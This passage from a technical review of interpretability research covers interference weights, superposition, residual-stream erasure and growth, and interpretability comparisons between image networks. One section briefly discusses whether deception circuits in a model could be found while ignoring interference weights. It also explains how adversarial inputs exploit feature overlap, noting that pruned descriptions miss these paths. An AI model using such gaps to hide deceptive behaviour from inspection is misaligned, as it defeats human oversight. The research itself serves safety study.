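Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights connect it to Arabic tokens, and these weights are mostly ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some of the most harmful weights remain among the helpful ones because effectiveness measures only the size of a change, not its direction.

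A feature that responds to line breaks in program code shows a different problem, which is that large inputs can almost cancel each other out. Its largest positive inputs come directly from the token's position, but position also reaches the feature through attention. When one of these two inputs rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99, so together they supply a roughly constant amount. Looking only at the largest positive inputs would therefore wrongly suggest that the feature detects where in a text a token is.

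The weights that explain the feature are negative. Spaces and other blank tokens have strong negative weights, so they need much more input from attention than a line break does to activate the feature. Attention detects that the surrounding text is code, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to the wrong tokens. These weights ranked highest by effectiveness. The position weights would have misled anyone who read them one at a time, although their combined effect is simple.

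To see how common such cases are, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, oversampling the most effective ones. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training had thus kept harmful weights from being among the most effective, but had not eliminated them.

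### How many connections the model needs

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them should leave a small set that researchers can read. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for assigning every token equal probability.

Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.0001 nats. Removing 70% raised it by 0.01, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones raised the loss much more.

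However, the 15% of weights that remain after the largest of these cuts still number about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, the predictions became much worse.

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, on average 47.6% were helpful, meaning they lowered the loss, while 12.7% had no effect and about 40% raised it. Scaled up to the whole model, that is an estimated total of about 158 million helpful weights. Many of them had a measured effect too small to distinguish from zero, but even without these, tens of percent of all weights were helpful.

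The helpful weights differ greatly in importance. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of all weights (about 8 million) would keep 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% (about 45 million) would keep 99%. The smaller set would be less than three times the size of the original model, and might be worth having if people could understand most of its weights. But finding it would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million weights. The estimates also assume that removing many weights at once has the same effect as removing them one at a time.

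That assumption is only roughly true. In the sample, the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones. If the effects simply added up, the harmful weights in the whole model would increase the loss by about 0.5 nats. But the same calculation has the helpful weights reducing the loss by about 6.1 nats, which is more than the model's entire 4.9-nat improvement over uniform guessing. The 0.5 nats is therefore a rough indication of how much interference raises this model's loss.

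### Why the model stays dense

Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference weights is necessary for reading a model's circuits from its weights, but not sufficient. After removing the ineffective weights, they still had tens of millions left. They suspect a better way of scoring weights would not help much, because so many of the remaining weights are helpful.

They blame the units they used to describe the model. The number of connections needed to describe a network depends on the units chosen. Suppose the model has learned that tokens which end a word are often followed by tokens which begin one. If there are 500 tokens of the first kind and 1,000 of the second, describing this rule token by token takes 500,000 helpful weights. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes a single weight. The transcoder may also contribute, because some of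 its features are still polysemantic, and the four attention heads probably are too.

Another possible reason is that overlap can be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines networks that compress features which tend to occur together. Their directions can overlap so that each feature helps the network recover the others, and interference then strengthens the signal instead of adding noise. In a language model, two tokens that usually appear in capitalized text could share part of their directions, and each would then raise the scores of capitalized continuations. The loss definition counts such a connection as real. A helpful weight is therefore not necessarily part of a separate circuit, and the 47.6% doesn't mean that the model stores 158 million separate things.

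### What a separated stream would change

The weight from "IN" to "utions" arises because 4,096 tokens have to pass through 256 dimensions, or 16 tokens per dimension. It cannot come from collisions between successive blocks, because the model has only one block, and it doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features, because it connects two tokens directly. Larger models also have many more tokens than dimensions. Meta's open model Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 tokens and a stream width of 4,096, or over 31 tokens per dimension, according to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025).

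This bottleneck would remain even if the small model's embedding, attention layer and MLP layer were given 256 dimensions each, because the direct path from input tokens to output tokens would be no wider.

Separation might reduce the interference, though. In the ordinary model, the output layer uses a single vector for "utions" to read from the embedding, the attention layer and the MLP layer. With separate dimensions, it could use a different vector for each, and training could lower the weight from "IN" without changing how "utions" responds to the attention and MLP layers. Turner and colleagues did not train a separated version for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the interference comes from sharing dimensions.

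### Interference across many layers

A one-layer model leaves out several sources of interference. GPT-2 small, for example, has 66 pairs of MLP layers with virtual weights between them. An error in one layer can change which features become active in the next, as in the packed networks, where errors eventually switched on circuits that should have stayed off. In a model with normalization, the effect of a virtual weight also depends on everything else in the residual stream.

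Depth also makes connections harder to interpret. In the small model, most connections begin or end at a token, whose meaning is clear. In the middle of a deep model, both ends are features that researchers extracted and labeled, so a connection could look strange because of interference or because a feature is mislabeled.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) reports this problem in an attempt to describe transcoder features from the weights alone, in models that included GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. One feature in layer 21 responds to insects that live on plants, especially larvae, but some of its strongest connections were to unrelated features. Connections were particularly noisy in the middle layers, where many features are active only in specific contexts. The method uses descriptions from earlier layers to explain later ones, so errors would accumulate unless the researchers checked each description.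 This is evidence that the weights of deep models are hard to interpret, but it doesn't show how much of the noise is due to interference.

More direct evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Turner and colleagues recount that many virtual weights in this model went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. In a separate 18-layer research model, Anthropic researchers found unused connections even among the largest positive weights. A toy experiment by Olah and colleagues suggests why unused connections can be so large. They trained a network on two sets of 100 features, with features from only one set present at a time. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within a set. This makes sense because a connection between features that never occur together has no effect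 on the loss, so training does not push it to be small.

An unused weight is not always interference. The text sample may have missed the rare cases in which the model uses it. A strong negative weight might also be the reason two features never occur together. Expected residual attribution counts only inputs on which the target feature is active, so it would give such a weight a score of zero. For weights that feed features, Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by recalculating whether the target would be active without the weight.

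Even so, measures of this kind take little compute and are useful in large models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner used the version that gives more weight to strongly active targets to study two features that both seemed to represent the color green. Suppressing one feature changed the model's answer to a question about the color of grass from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. By this measure, the feature with no effect was connected mainly to features for color codes in web design, and the other was connected to features for color names. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the web design feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

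They then tested the method on ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the model's answer to a given question. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to affect the answer. Given only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, it had an average score of 0.457 (0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5). Adding the connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes improved it to 0.355. The improvement is modest and the sample is small. The test didn't include unfiltered virtual weights, so it shows that the filtered connections contain useful information, but not how much the filtering contributed.

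### Whether safety researchers can ignore interference weights

Olah and colleagues suggest that people who want to know whether a model has harmful goals may be able to ignore interference weights. Training does not favor these weights, since they make predictions worse or leave them unchanged. A circuit for deceiving users, for example, would presumably consist of weights that training had reinforced. If so, researchers could look for it in a much smaller set of connections. Olah and colleagues think this is probably at least roughly right, but they are not fully convinced and say the idea needs close scrutiny. They also suggest that understanding whole models from their weights may be possible only if the idea holds.

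Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail, are the main reason for doubt. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* points out that interference stays manageable on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally.

Suppose 40 features are active at strength 1, and each overlaps with a target feature by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. If the signs are random, most of the overlaps cancel out, and the typical error is 0.05 × √40, or about 0.3. An attacker who activates 40 features with only positive overlaps can raise the error to 0.05 × 40 = 2, twice the strength of an active feature.

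*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples in toy models and in ResNet18, an image classifier. Its three experiments suggest that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples. They don't show how much it contributes, or whether the same holds for language models.

The methods for finding interference weights are least reliable in these cases. Effectiveness, helpfulness and expected residual attribution are averages over ordinary text, so a connection between two features that never occur together in that text counts as useless, however large it is. Removing it also removes a path that an attacker could use. A description of the model without interference weights can therefore help explain what the model learned to do in training, but it can't guarantee how the original model will behave on unusual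 inputs. The problem can also arise without an attacker, when people use a model in situations that its training text did not cover. Researchers could check how much this matters by comparing the full and reduced models on adversarial inputs as well as on ordinary text.

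## Trained language models: how layers divide and clear the stream

In a language model with many blocks, unlike in the one-layer model, the outputs of different blocks can interfere with each other in the residual stream. Layers could learn during training to reduce this interference by writing along different directions, removing outputs that no later layer needs, or writing more strongly than earlier layers. Researchers have found signs of all three in trained models, but the measurements rarely show how much interference remains.

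### Narrow channels between attention heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the directions that attention heads in GPT-2 small use to pass information to one another. They started with heads whose roles other researchers had already worked out. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". A duplicate token head detects that "John" has appeared before. Inhibition heads in later blocks read this signal and reduce a mover head's attention to "John", so the mover head copies "Mary" instead.

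Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for the connection between two heads. If W₁ is the matrix through which one head writes and W₂ the matrix through which a later head reads, the score is

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖),

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In GPT-2 small, this score was mostly noise. Heads that are known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore used a standard method, singular value decomposition, to split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. Now the connections stood out. In one inhibition head, a single component scored five standard deviations above the average component for its connection to the mover head. The duplicate token head reached the inhibition heads through two components.

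These channels take up only one or two of the stream's 768 dimensions. Removing the best-connected component of an inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%. The researchers then replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a vector along its channel. By changing the vector's length and sign, they could switch the mover head's attention between the first and second name, whatever the names were. When they swapped the contents of the channels between pairs of similar texts, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by 97.5%, and the model changed its answer in 35% of cases.

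The method did not find such a channel for the connection that lets an induction head locate its match, where the earlier head's output feeds the later head's keys. The score measures only how strongly two heads are connected, not whether other layers write to the same directions, so a narrow channel can still pick up interference.

### A limit on longer lists

Merullo and colleagues then tested the inhibition heads on shopping lists. The text names several objects, repeats all but one in a different order, and stops where the missing object should come. GPT-2 small got 64% right with three objects and did worse on longer lists.

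With more than two objects, one component was not enough to direct the mover head to every position in the list. The researchers therefore varied three components together, trying 21 values for each, or 9,261 combinations. Some regions of the resulting three-dimensional space directed the mover head to the first object and others to the last, and each additional object took up a wedge between them. At about nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and started to break up.

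With three objects, setting the three components to a region that matched the correct answer's position raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The gains were smaller on long lists, where the regions were fragmented. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the model fails partly because too many positions crowd into this space.

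The intervention used the correct answer and added no dimensions, so its success suggests that lack of room is not the only problem. On shorter lists, the space has a usable region for each object, but the model often fails to select the right one. The crowding on longer lists is also weak evidence about whether the whole stream is too narrow. The three directions make up less than half a percent of the stream's 768 dimensions, and the objects are crowded there by one another, not by the outputs of unrelated layers. Training a model with more dimensions for list positions would better test whether room is the limit.

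### Whether adjacent blocks line up

A channel between two heads carries only a small part of what their blocks write. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, compared whole blocks in three larger models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They calculated each block's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the stream before the block changes the stream after it. They then measured the overlap between the 64 output directions along which a block produces its largest changes and the 64 input directions to which the next block responds most strongly. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if they are entirely at right angles. Two random sets would score 64/d, where d is the width of the stream, or 0.016 at a width of 4,096.

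Llama's average score was 0.016, the same as chance. Gemma also scored 0.016, slightly below its chance level of 0.025, which is higher because its stream is narrower. OLMo scored 0.016 before training and 0.032 after.

A block's Jacobian includes the old contents of the stream, which pass through unchanged, so the researchers repeated the comparison without them. Llama's score was still only 0.019, but OLMo's rose to 0.060, with values between 0.09 and 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. If about nine of the 64 directions matched perfectly and the rest were random, the score would be 0.15. Training had therefore produced some coordination between OLMo's middle layers. Llama showed no such peak, and Fernando and Guitchounts leave open whether the peak is specific to OLMo.

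These results are evidence against a pipeline in which each block passes its main output to the next. They are not evidence that layers have learned to use separate subspaces, because random subspaces of this size barely overlap in 4,096 dimensions and the untrained model scored the same as the trained Llama. The earlier finding that four neighboring layers of another model shared one region of about 180 dimensions is also evidence against learned separation.

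Narrow channels like those in GPT-2 could still exist in these models. One perfectly matched direction would add only 1/64 to the score, and channels between distant blocks would not affect it. The researchers also ran each block on one token at a time, so its attention heads had no other tokens to read from.

### Erasing earlier outputs

Hand-built transformers can free part of the stream by reading an old output and writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some heads and neurons in trained models do this too, and called it memory management. Their evidence came from the weights, which showed that some MLP neurons wrote in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, and that some attention heads attended mainly to the current token and reversed part of what they read there. Elhage and colleagues warned that these components might delete information only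 under certain conditions, rather than to free space in general.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, tested the idea in a model with four blocks and a stream width of 512. They tracked how much of a component's output b remained in the stream x, using the ratio

(x · b) / ‖b‖².

A value of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means nothing is left along its direction. For one head in the first block, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second block. In the third block's attention layer, the ratio fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the first head's output.

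The researchers checked that the six heads were responding to this output by subtracting it from the values the heads read, while leaving it in the stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91 instead of falling to 0.12. This is strong evidence of erasure, but only for one head in one small model. The term "memory management" also implies that later layers use the freed space, which this evidence doesn't show.

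Erasure can mislead researchers even when it helps the model. In direct logit attribution, they multiply a component's output by the model's output matrix to see which next tokens it favors. They assume that the output is still in the stream at the end. In a text about a cupboard that should continue with "bottom" rather than "top", the erased head appeared to favor "bottom". But its score was about the same when Janiak and colleagues gave it unrelated text as input, so it could not have been using the text to find the answer. Across random texts, the erasing heads canceled on average about 61% of the erased head's apparent effect on the choice between the two most likely tokens.

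Two later measurements in larger models differ on where erasure happens. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the directions that MLP neurons read and write in 12 models. The neurons in these models are gated, so each reads along two directions and combines the results. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction similar to one they read, and in some early-middle layers about half did. More than 80% of these neurons reinforced what they read if a second condition was met. Neurons that weakened what they read appeared mostly in the last few layers. Earlier research on GPT-2, whose neurons read along only one direction, had found weakening neurons mostly in the earlier layers.

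Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, instead measured what layers write while the model runs. They gave Llama 3.1 70B ten math problems and calculated the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it was added to. A negative value suggests that the layer removes something from the stream, a value near zero suggests that it adds something new, and a positive value suggests that it reinforces what is already there. After a few early layers, most values were negative until near the middle of the model, where they became positive. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) relies on this change of sign to estimate how much of its depth a model uses.

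The neurons' weights suggest reinforcement in early layers and removal in late ones, while the layers' outputs suggest the reverse. Differences between the measurements could explain the disagreement. Gerstner and Schütze counted every neuron equally and compared what each one writes only with what it reads. Csordás and colleagues compared the combined output of attention and MLP layers with the whole stream, which a few large components can dominate. A layer could reinforce many small features while shrinking one large component, and its total output would point against the stream. Csordás and colleagues also note that superposition makes the cosine hard to interpret, and that a layer that writes new features while erasing old ones would appear only to erase.

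One neuron in the last block of OLMo 7B may do something closer to removing interference. It writes along a direction related to the word "again". When the stream points in the opposite direction, the neuron reduces that component, often in texts that have nothing to do with "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that unrelated features had accidentally pushed the stream this way because their directions overlap with this one, and that the neuron corrects the error. If so, the model has learned a counterpart to the error correction that theorists build into packed networks, but this is still only a hypothesis about one neuron.

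### Stream growth and the dilution of early outputs

Layers can also make old outputs less important without removing them. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the stream vector's length grows by an average of about 4.5% per block in GPT-2 XL, or about eightfold over the model's 48 blocks. Because each layer normalizes the stream before reading it, an output from the first block that stays the same length has only about an eighth of its original share by the end.

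Some growth is unavoidable when layers keep adding vectors. If all outputs were equally long and at right angles to each other, the stream's length would be proportional to the square root of their number, and its growth would slow with depth. A constant growth rate of 4.5% therefore requires later layers to write longer vectors. The report's preferred explanation is that normalization makes an old feature hard to cancel but easy to overshadow. A layer can overshadow a feature just by writing something larger, but to cancel it, the layer has to find the feature's direction and strength and write the exact negative.

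Overshadowing doesn't free any dimensions, and it increases interference for layers that still use an early feature. If later features are eight times as strong as an early one, the error in reading the early one is eight times as large relative to its signal as it would be if they were equally strong. The model can avoid this by writing the early feature again more strongly, and neurons that reinforce what they read may do this.

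Designers of new architectures call this effect dilution and treat it as a defect. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes nearly exponential growth and argues that deep layers must learn ever larger outputs to have any effect. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) cites the difficulty of retrieving early features as a reason to use several streams. The team behind the Kimi models replaced the fixed sum with attention over the outputs of earlier layers, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

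In Llama 3.1 70B, dilution also limits what later layers can do. Csordás and colleagues found that each layer's output was a fairly constant fraction of the stream's length in the first half of the model. This fraction dropped sharply around the middle and recovered only in the last few layers. Later layers could compensate by increasing their weights, but most models are trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

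Fernando and Guitchounts measured how many kinds of early change reach the end of a model. They multiplied the Jacobians of all blocks in Llama 3.1 8B, which gives the effect of a small change at the start on the final stream. Of 4,096 possible directions, only about seven had much effect. In OLMo, training reduced the number from about 326 to 42. These results suggest that most small changes to an early output would barely affect the final stream. Llama could still use more than seven features of its input, because the measure gives most weight to the strongest effects and again leaves out information from other tokens.

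### Normalization links every read to every write

Because normalization rescales the whole stream, a layer that reads along the direction w gets

(w · x) / s(x),

where s(x) is the overall size of the stream. A write at right angles to w can therefore still change the reading.

Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and contains a feature with strength 2. If normalization scales the stream to length 1, a layer reads the feature as 0.2. If another layer then adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to everything already there, the stream's length becomes √200, or about 14.1, and the reading falls to 0.14. A neuron that responds only above 0.15 would no longer detect the feature, even though the added vector doesn't overlap with the feature's direction.

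Unlike overlapping directions, normalization doesn't make a feature harder to distinguish from cross-talk, because it shrinks both by the same factor. The shrinking still matters because the layer's thresholds stay the same. To prevent it, a model with a separated stream would have to normalize each layer's dimensions separately.

The stream's length also affects how much a write can change its direction. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that two streams with the same direction but different lengths produce similar layer outputs, because the layer receives only the normalized version. But the same output turns a longer stream less. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns a stream of length 5 by about 11 degrees, but one of length 20 by only about 3.

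### Whether the residual stream is linear

John Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that people infer too much from the fact that layers add their outputs. If a researcher adds a vector v at layer 5, the stream at layer 20 changes by v plus any changes in the outputs of layers 6 to 19. Those outputs change because the layers read a different stream, and they change nonlinearly because of normalization and the nonlinear functions in the MLPs. Attention can also bring in different information from other tokens.

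Hewitt adds that, by the same standard, a network without residual connections is also linear, because its current state is a weighted sum of all layer outputs, with a weight of 1 for the latest layer and 0 for the others. In his view, researchers who steer a model by adding vectors, or who read predictions directly from its middle layers, should justify these methods by how well they work. He accepts that the methods sometimes work well, perhaps because residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that use the stream additively.

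The usual reply is that almost all of normalization's steps are fixed linear operations, as Elhage and colleagues note, and researchers can fold these into the weights of neighboring layers. The remaining step, division by the stream's size, multiplies the whole vector by one number. If researchers record this number for a given input and hold it fixed, each earlier output makes an exact, separate contribution to a later layer's input. Elhage and colleagues concede that this makes it harder to compare paths that run through different layers. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) describes the remaining division as a long-standing obstacle for interpretability methods.

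The reply works for breaking down a computation that has already happened, but it doesn't answer Hewitt's objection about interventions. Adding a vector changes the recorded number, and the MLPs would be nonlinear even without normalization.

An experiment in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, 2025) supports both points. Baroni removed normalization from every GPT-2 model through additional training, which raised GPT-2 XL's validation loss by only 0.03 nats. Direct logit attribution then gave each component's exact direct effect on the output. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal value, did not become significantly more accurate, so normalization was probably not the main source of its errors. Baroni also found that GPT-2's "confidence neurons", which adjust how certain the model's predictions are, became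 inactive without normalization. The original models had apparently learned to use the link between the stream's size and their predictions.

### Overlaps that recur across models

*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that some overlaps recur across language models. Overlaps that are accidents of training should instead differ from one model to another, as the interference weights did in Anthropic's toy models.

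They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, and had another language model describe each feature in words. They then looked for pairs of features with unrelated descriptions whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.4, and for similar pairs in the other model. This gave 459,229 shared pairs. One recurring type of pair combined places with programming-language data types. In a summary for the 2026 ICLR conference, Gong and colleagues write that superposition in language models "is NOT random".

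That conclusion is hard to avoid, at least for these pairs. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036, so crowding alone would almost never produce an overlap of 0.4, which is 11 times as large.

Still, some pairs may be more closely related than their descriptions suggest. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for less obvious connections, such as shared situations or causes, and at least one found a plausible connection in 27.7% of pairs. In a separate test, a language model compared strongly overlapping pairs with weakly overlapping ones whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It judged the strongly overlapping pair to be more closely related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This suggests at least some of the overlap reflects real relationships in the text, which both models could have learned.

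The evidence from larger models is weaker. Gong and colleagues checked whether text that activates the overlapping features makes related words more likely. For places, related words were among Llama 3.1 70B's 30 most likely next tokens in 28.2% of cases with such text, compared with 24.5% with random text. For science terms in Gemma 2 9B, the rates were nearly the same, at 20.4% and 20.2%, and several other kinds of features showed no clear transfer.

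The recurring pairs are also a small minority. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, which form about 537 million pairs at a single point in the network, and most of the remaining overlaps could still be random. The recurring overlaps don't contradict the toy models, where features occurred independently of each other, so training didn't favor any particular overlap. Features of real text occur together in patterns that different models can learn, and overlap between related features can even help predictions. Recurrence across models is therefore a sign that a connection is real, but it doesn't prove that the connection is useful to the model.

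### Interference between layers and within a layer

The recurring overlaps are between features at the same point in a network, and the list experiment involves positions that share a few directions. Neither result shows that unrelated layers interfere with each other, and giving each layer its own dimensions might not change either one.

Erasure and stream growth are more relevant to collisions between layers, but both have other possible explanations. A model may erase a feature to avoid a wrong prediction rather than to free space. Later layers may write larger vectors to have an effect on a stream whose norm is already large. Neither finding measures how much old output remains or how much it disturbs later reads, so they don't show how much of the potential demand of 60 outputs per dimension in GPT-2 small turns into interference.

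Csordás and colleagues came closer to measuring such effects. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on math problems, skipping one layer at a time, and recorded how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer removes both its useful information and any interference it causes. When the skipped layer was in the second half of the model, the outputs of later layers changed little, so neither can have affected those layers much on these problems. Skipping these layers still changed the model's predictions, because the output layer reads the sum of what they write, and interference can occur there.

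Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers much more than skipping one in the second half, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the change came from losing useful information. Measuring that share would require knowing what each later layer needs, or training comparable networks with and without a shared stream.

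## Image networks that add, append or do neither

Older image classifiers offer a rough comparison between networks with and without a shared stream. InceptionV1 (2014), also called GoogLeNet, has no residual stream. ResNet (2015) adds each block's output to a shared stream, and DenseNet (2016) appends each layer's output. Their designers wanted better accuracy and weren't testing interference, so the networks also differ in many other ways.

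### Three ways to connect layers

An image network divides the image into a grid and stores a vector at each position. Each entry in the vector belongs to a channel, which researchers usually treat as one neuron, or unit. The number of channels corresponds to the stream width of a transformer. A convolutional layer computes each new channel as a weighted sum over all channels in a small patch of the grid, then usually applies a ReLU.

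| Network | Output of a layer | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | x_(l+1) = F_l(x_l) | 256 in the first module, 1,024 in the last |
| ResNet-152 | x_(l+1) = ReLU(x_l + F_l(x_l)) | 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 in four stages |
| DenseNet-161 | x_(l+1) = [x_l, F_l(x_l)] | 48 more with each layer, 2,208 at the end |

Each InceptionV1 module has four parallel branches, whose outputs are concatenated. The next module receives only these outputs, so information from an early module must pass through every module in between to reach a later one.

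ResNet adds each block's output to a shared stream, as a transformer does, but applies a ReLU after each addition. Its longest stage has 36 blocks, each with 256 neurons that write into the same 1,024 channels. That is nine outputs per channel, compared with 60 in GPT-2 small.

DenseNet appends outputs as Transformer Programs do, but only within each of four groups of layers. Between groups, a transition layer mixes all channels and halves their number, for example from 2,112 to 1,056 between the third and fourth groups. Layers' outputs therefore stay separate within a group but can overlap in later groups.

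### Cat faces and car fronts in one neuron

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They generated images that most strongly activate the neuron, which showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no subtle feature common to all of them. Such neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

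The researchers also traced how one such mixture arises. A neuron in the middle of the network detects cars by responding to windows at the top of a patch and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. Since cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

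This is clear evidence that polysemantic neurons can form without a residual stream. It is weaker evidence of superposition in the strict sense, because a neuron could also respond to both cars and dogs if the features were rotated relative to the neurons, even in a network with enough room for both. But Elhage and colleagues' toy networks showed superposition without a stream that several layers write to, and some could compute absolute values in superposition.

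The lack of a stream may even have encouraged the mixing in InceptionV1. In a ResNet, the output of the car neuron could stay in the stream for later blocks to read. In InceptionV1, the next module has to pass the information on with only 528 neurons, which must also represent new features. One of its branches compresses 512 channels to 32 before detecting larger patterns. Many features therefore have to share a small space inside a single module.

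Researchers can sometimes separate the different meanings of a single neuron. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a method called PURE, which assigns a neuron's behavior to the different paths through the network that activate it. The resulting units have clearer meanings, even though the method leaves the weights unchanged. This suggests that several circuits often share one neuron, as in the packed networks that theorists have built.

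### How Network Dissection matches units to concepts

The InceptionV1 examples don't show whether polysemantic neurons are more or less common in networks with a shared stream. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to compare whole networks by counting the units that match concepts people recognize.

They collected images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colors. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. For each unit, the method works as follows:

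1. It runs the network on all images and finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold.
3. It compares this region with the pixels of each concept, using the intersection over union: IoU = (pixels in both) / (pixels in either).
4. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, it counts the unit as a detector for that concept.

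The IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 10,000 pixels, cars cover 30,000, and the two overlap on 2,000. The IoU is 2,000/38,000, or about 0.05, so the unit counts as a car detector even though 80% of its marked area contains no car and could be cat faces. If a unit matches several concepts, the method keeps only the best match, so a polysemantic unit can count as a detector of a single concept.

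Bau and colleagues measure a layer's interpretability by counting its unique detectors, the different concepts that at least one unit matches. By this measure, ResNet's last convolutional layer came first, followed by those of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. In those three networks, each layer's output replaces the one before. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) later added DenseNet, which came second to ResNet.

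Zhou, Bau and Torralba's *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* gives exact figures for AlexNet and ResNet, counting only units that detect objects. The networks were trained on either ImageNet (mostly pictures of single objects) or Places (pictures of scenes).

| Network | Training images | Units in layer | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 (19%) | 21 |
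| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 (32%) | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 (42%) | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 2,048 | 774 (38%) | 84 |

ResNet has far more object detectors than AlexNet, and they make up a larger share of its units. This could suggest that a shared stream does no harm and may even help.

### Differences in width, depth and training

ResNet's last layer also has eight times as many units as AlexNet's, so it has more chances to match a concept, but it detects fewer different objects per unit. With Places, AlexNet detects about 16 per 100 units and ResNet only four. Among the five networks, VGG had the most unique detectors per unit. Zhou and colleagues preferred the total because it better reflects how many different concepts a network covers, but the choice of measure changes which network ranks first.

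Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width by widening the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units. They also replaced the fully connected layers with a simpler output stage. The number of unique detectors rose considerably, while accuracy changed by no more than about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. Width could therefore explain part of ResNet's lead over AlexNet, but probably not all of it.

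The networks also differ in depth and accuracy. Zhou, Bau and colleagues list error rates of 15.3% for AlexNet, 8.5% for VGG, 7.8% for GoogLeNet and 4.4% for ResNet in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*. ResNet has more than 100 convolutional layers, compared with five in AlexNet. Deeper layers generally contain more object detectors, so a very deep network might have many of them even without a shared stream. The training images matter too, since the same AlexNet architecture detected almost twice as many different objects after training on Places as after training on ImageNet.

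ResNet uses batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, while the original AlexNet does not. This should have reduced ResNet's number of unique detectors. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization to AlexNet, the number of unique detectors fell sharply, even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its features away from individual units.

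The comparison also uses the last stage of ResNet, where the stream is least crowded. This stage starts with 1,024 channels from the previous stage and has three blocks with 512 neurons each. Together these supply 2,560 outputs for 2,048 channels, or 1.25 per channel. If interference between blocks makes units harder to recognize, the effect should be clearer in the stage with 36 blocks.

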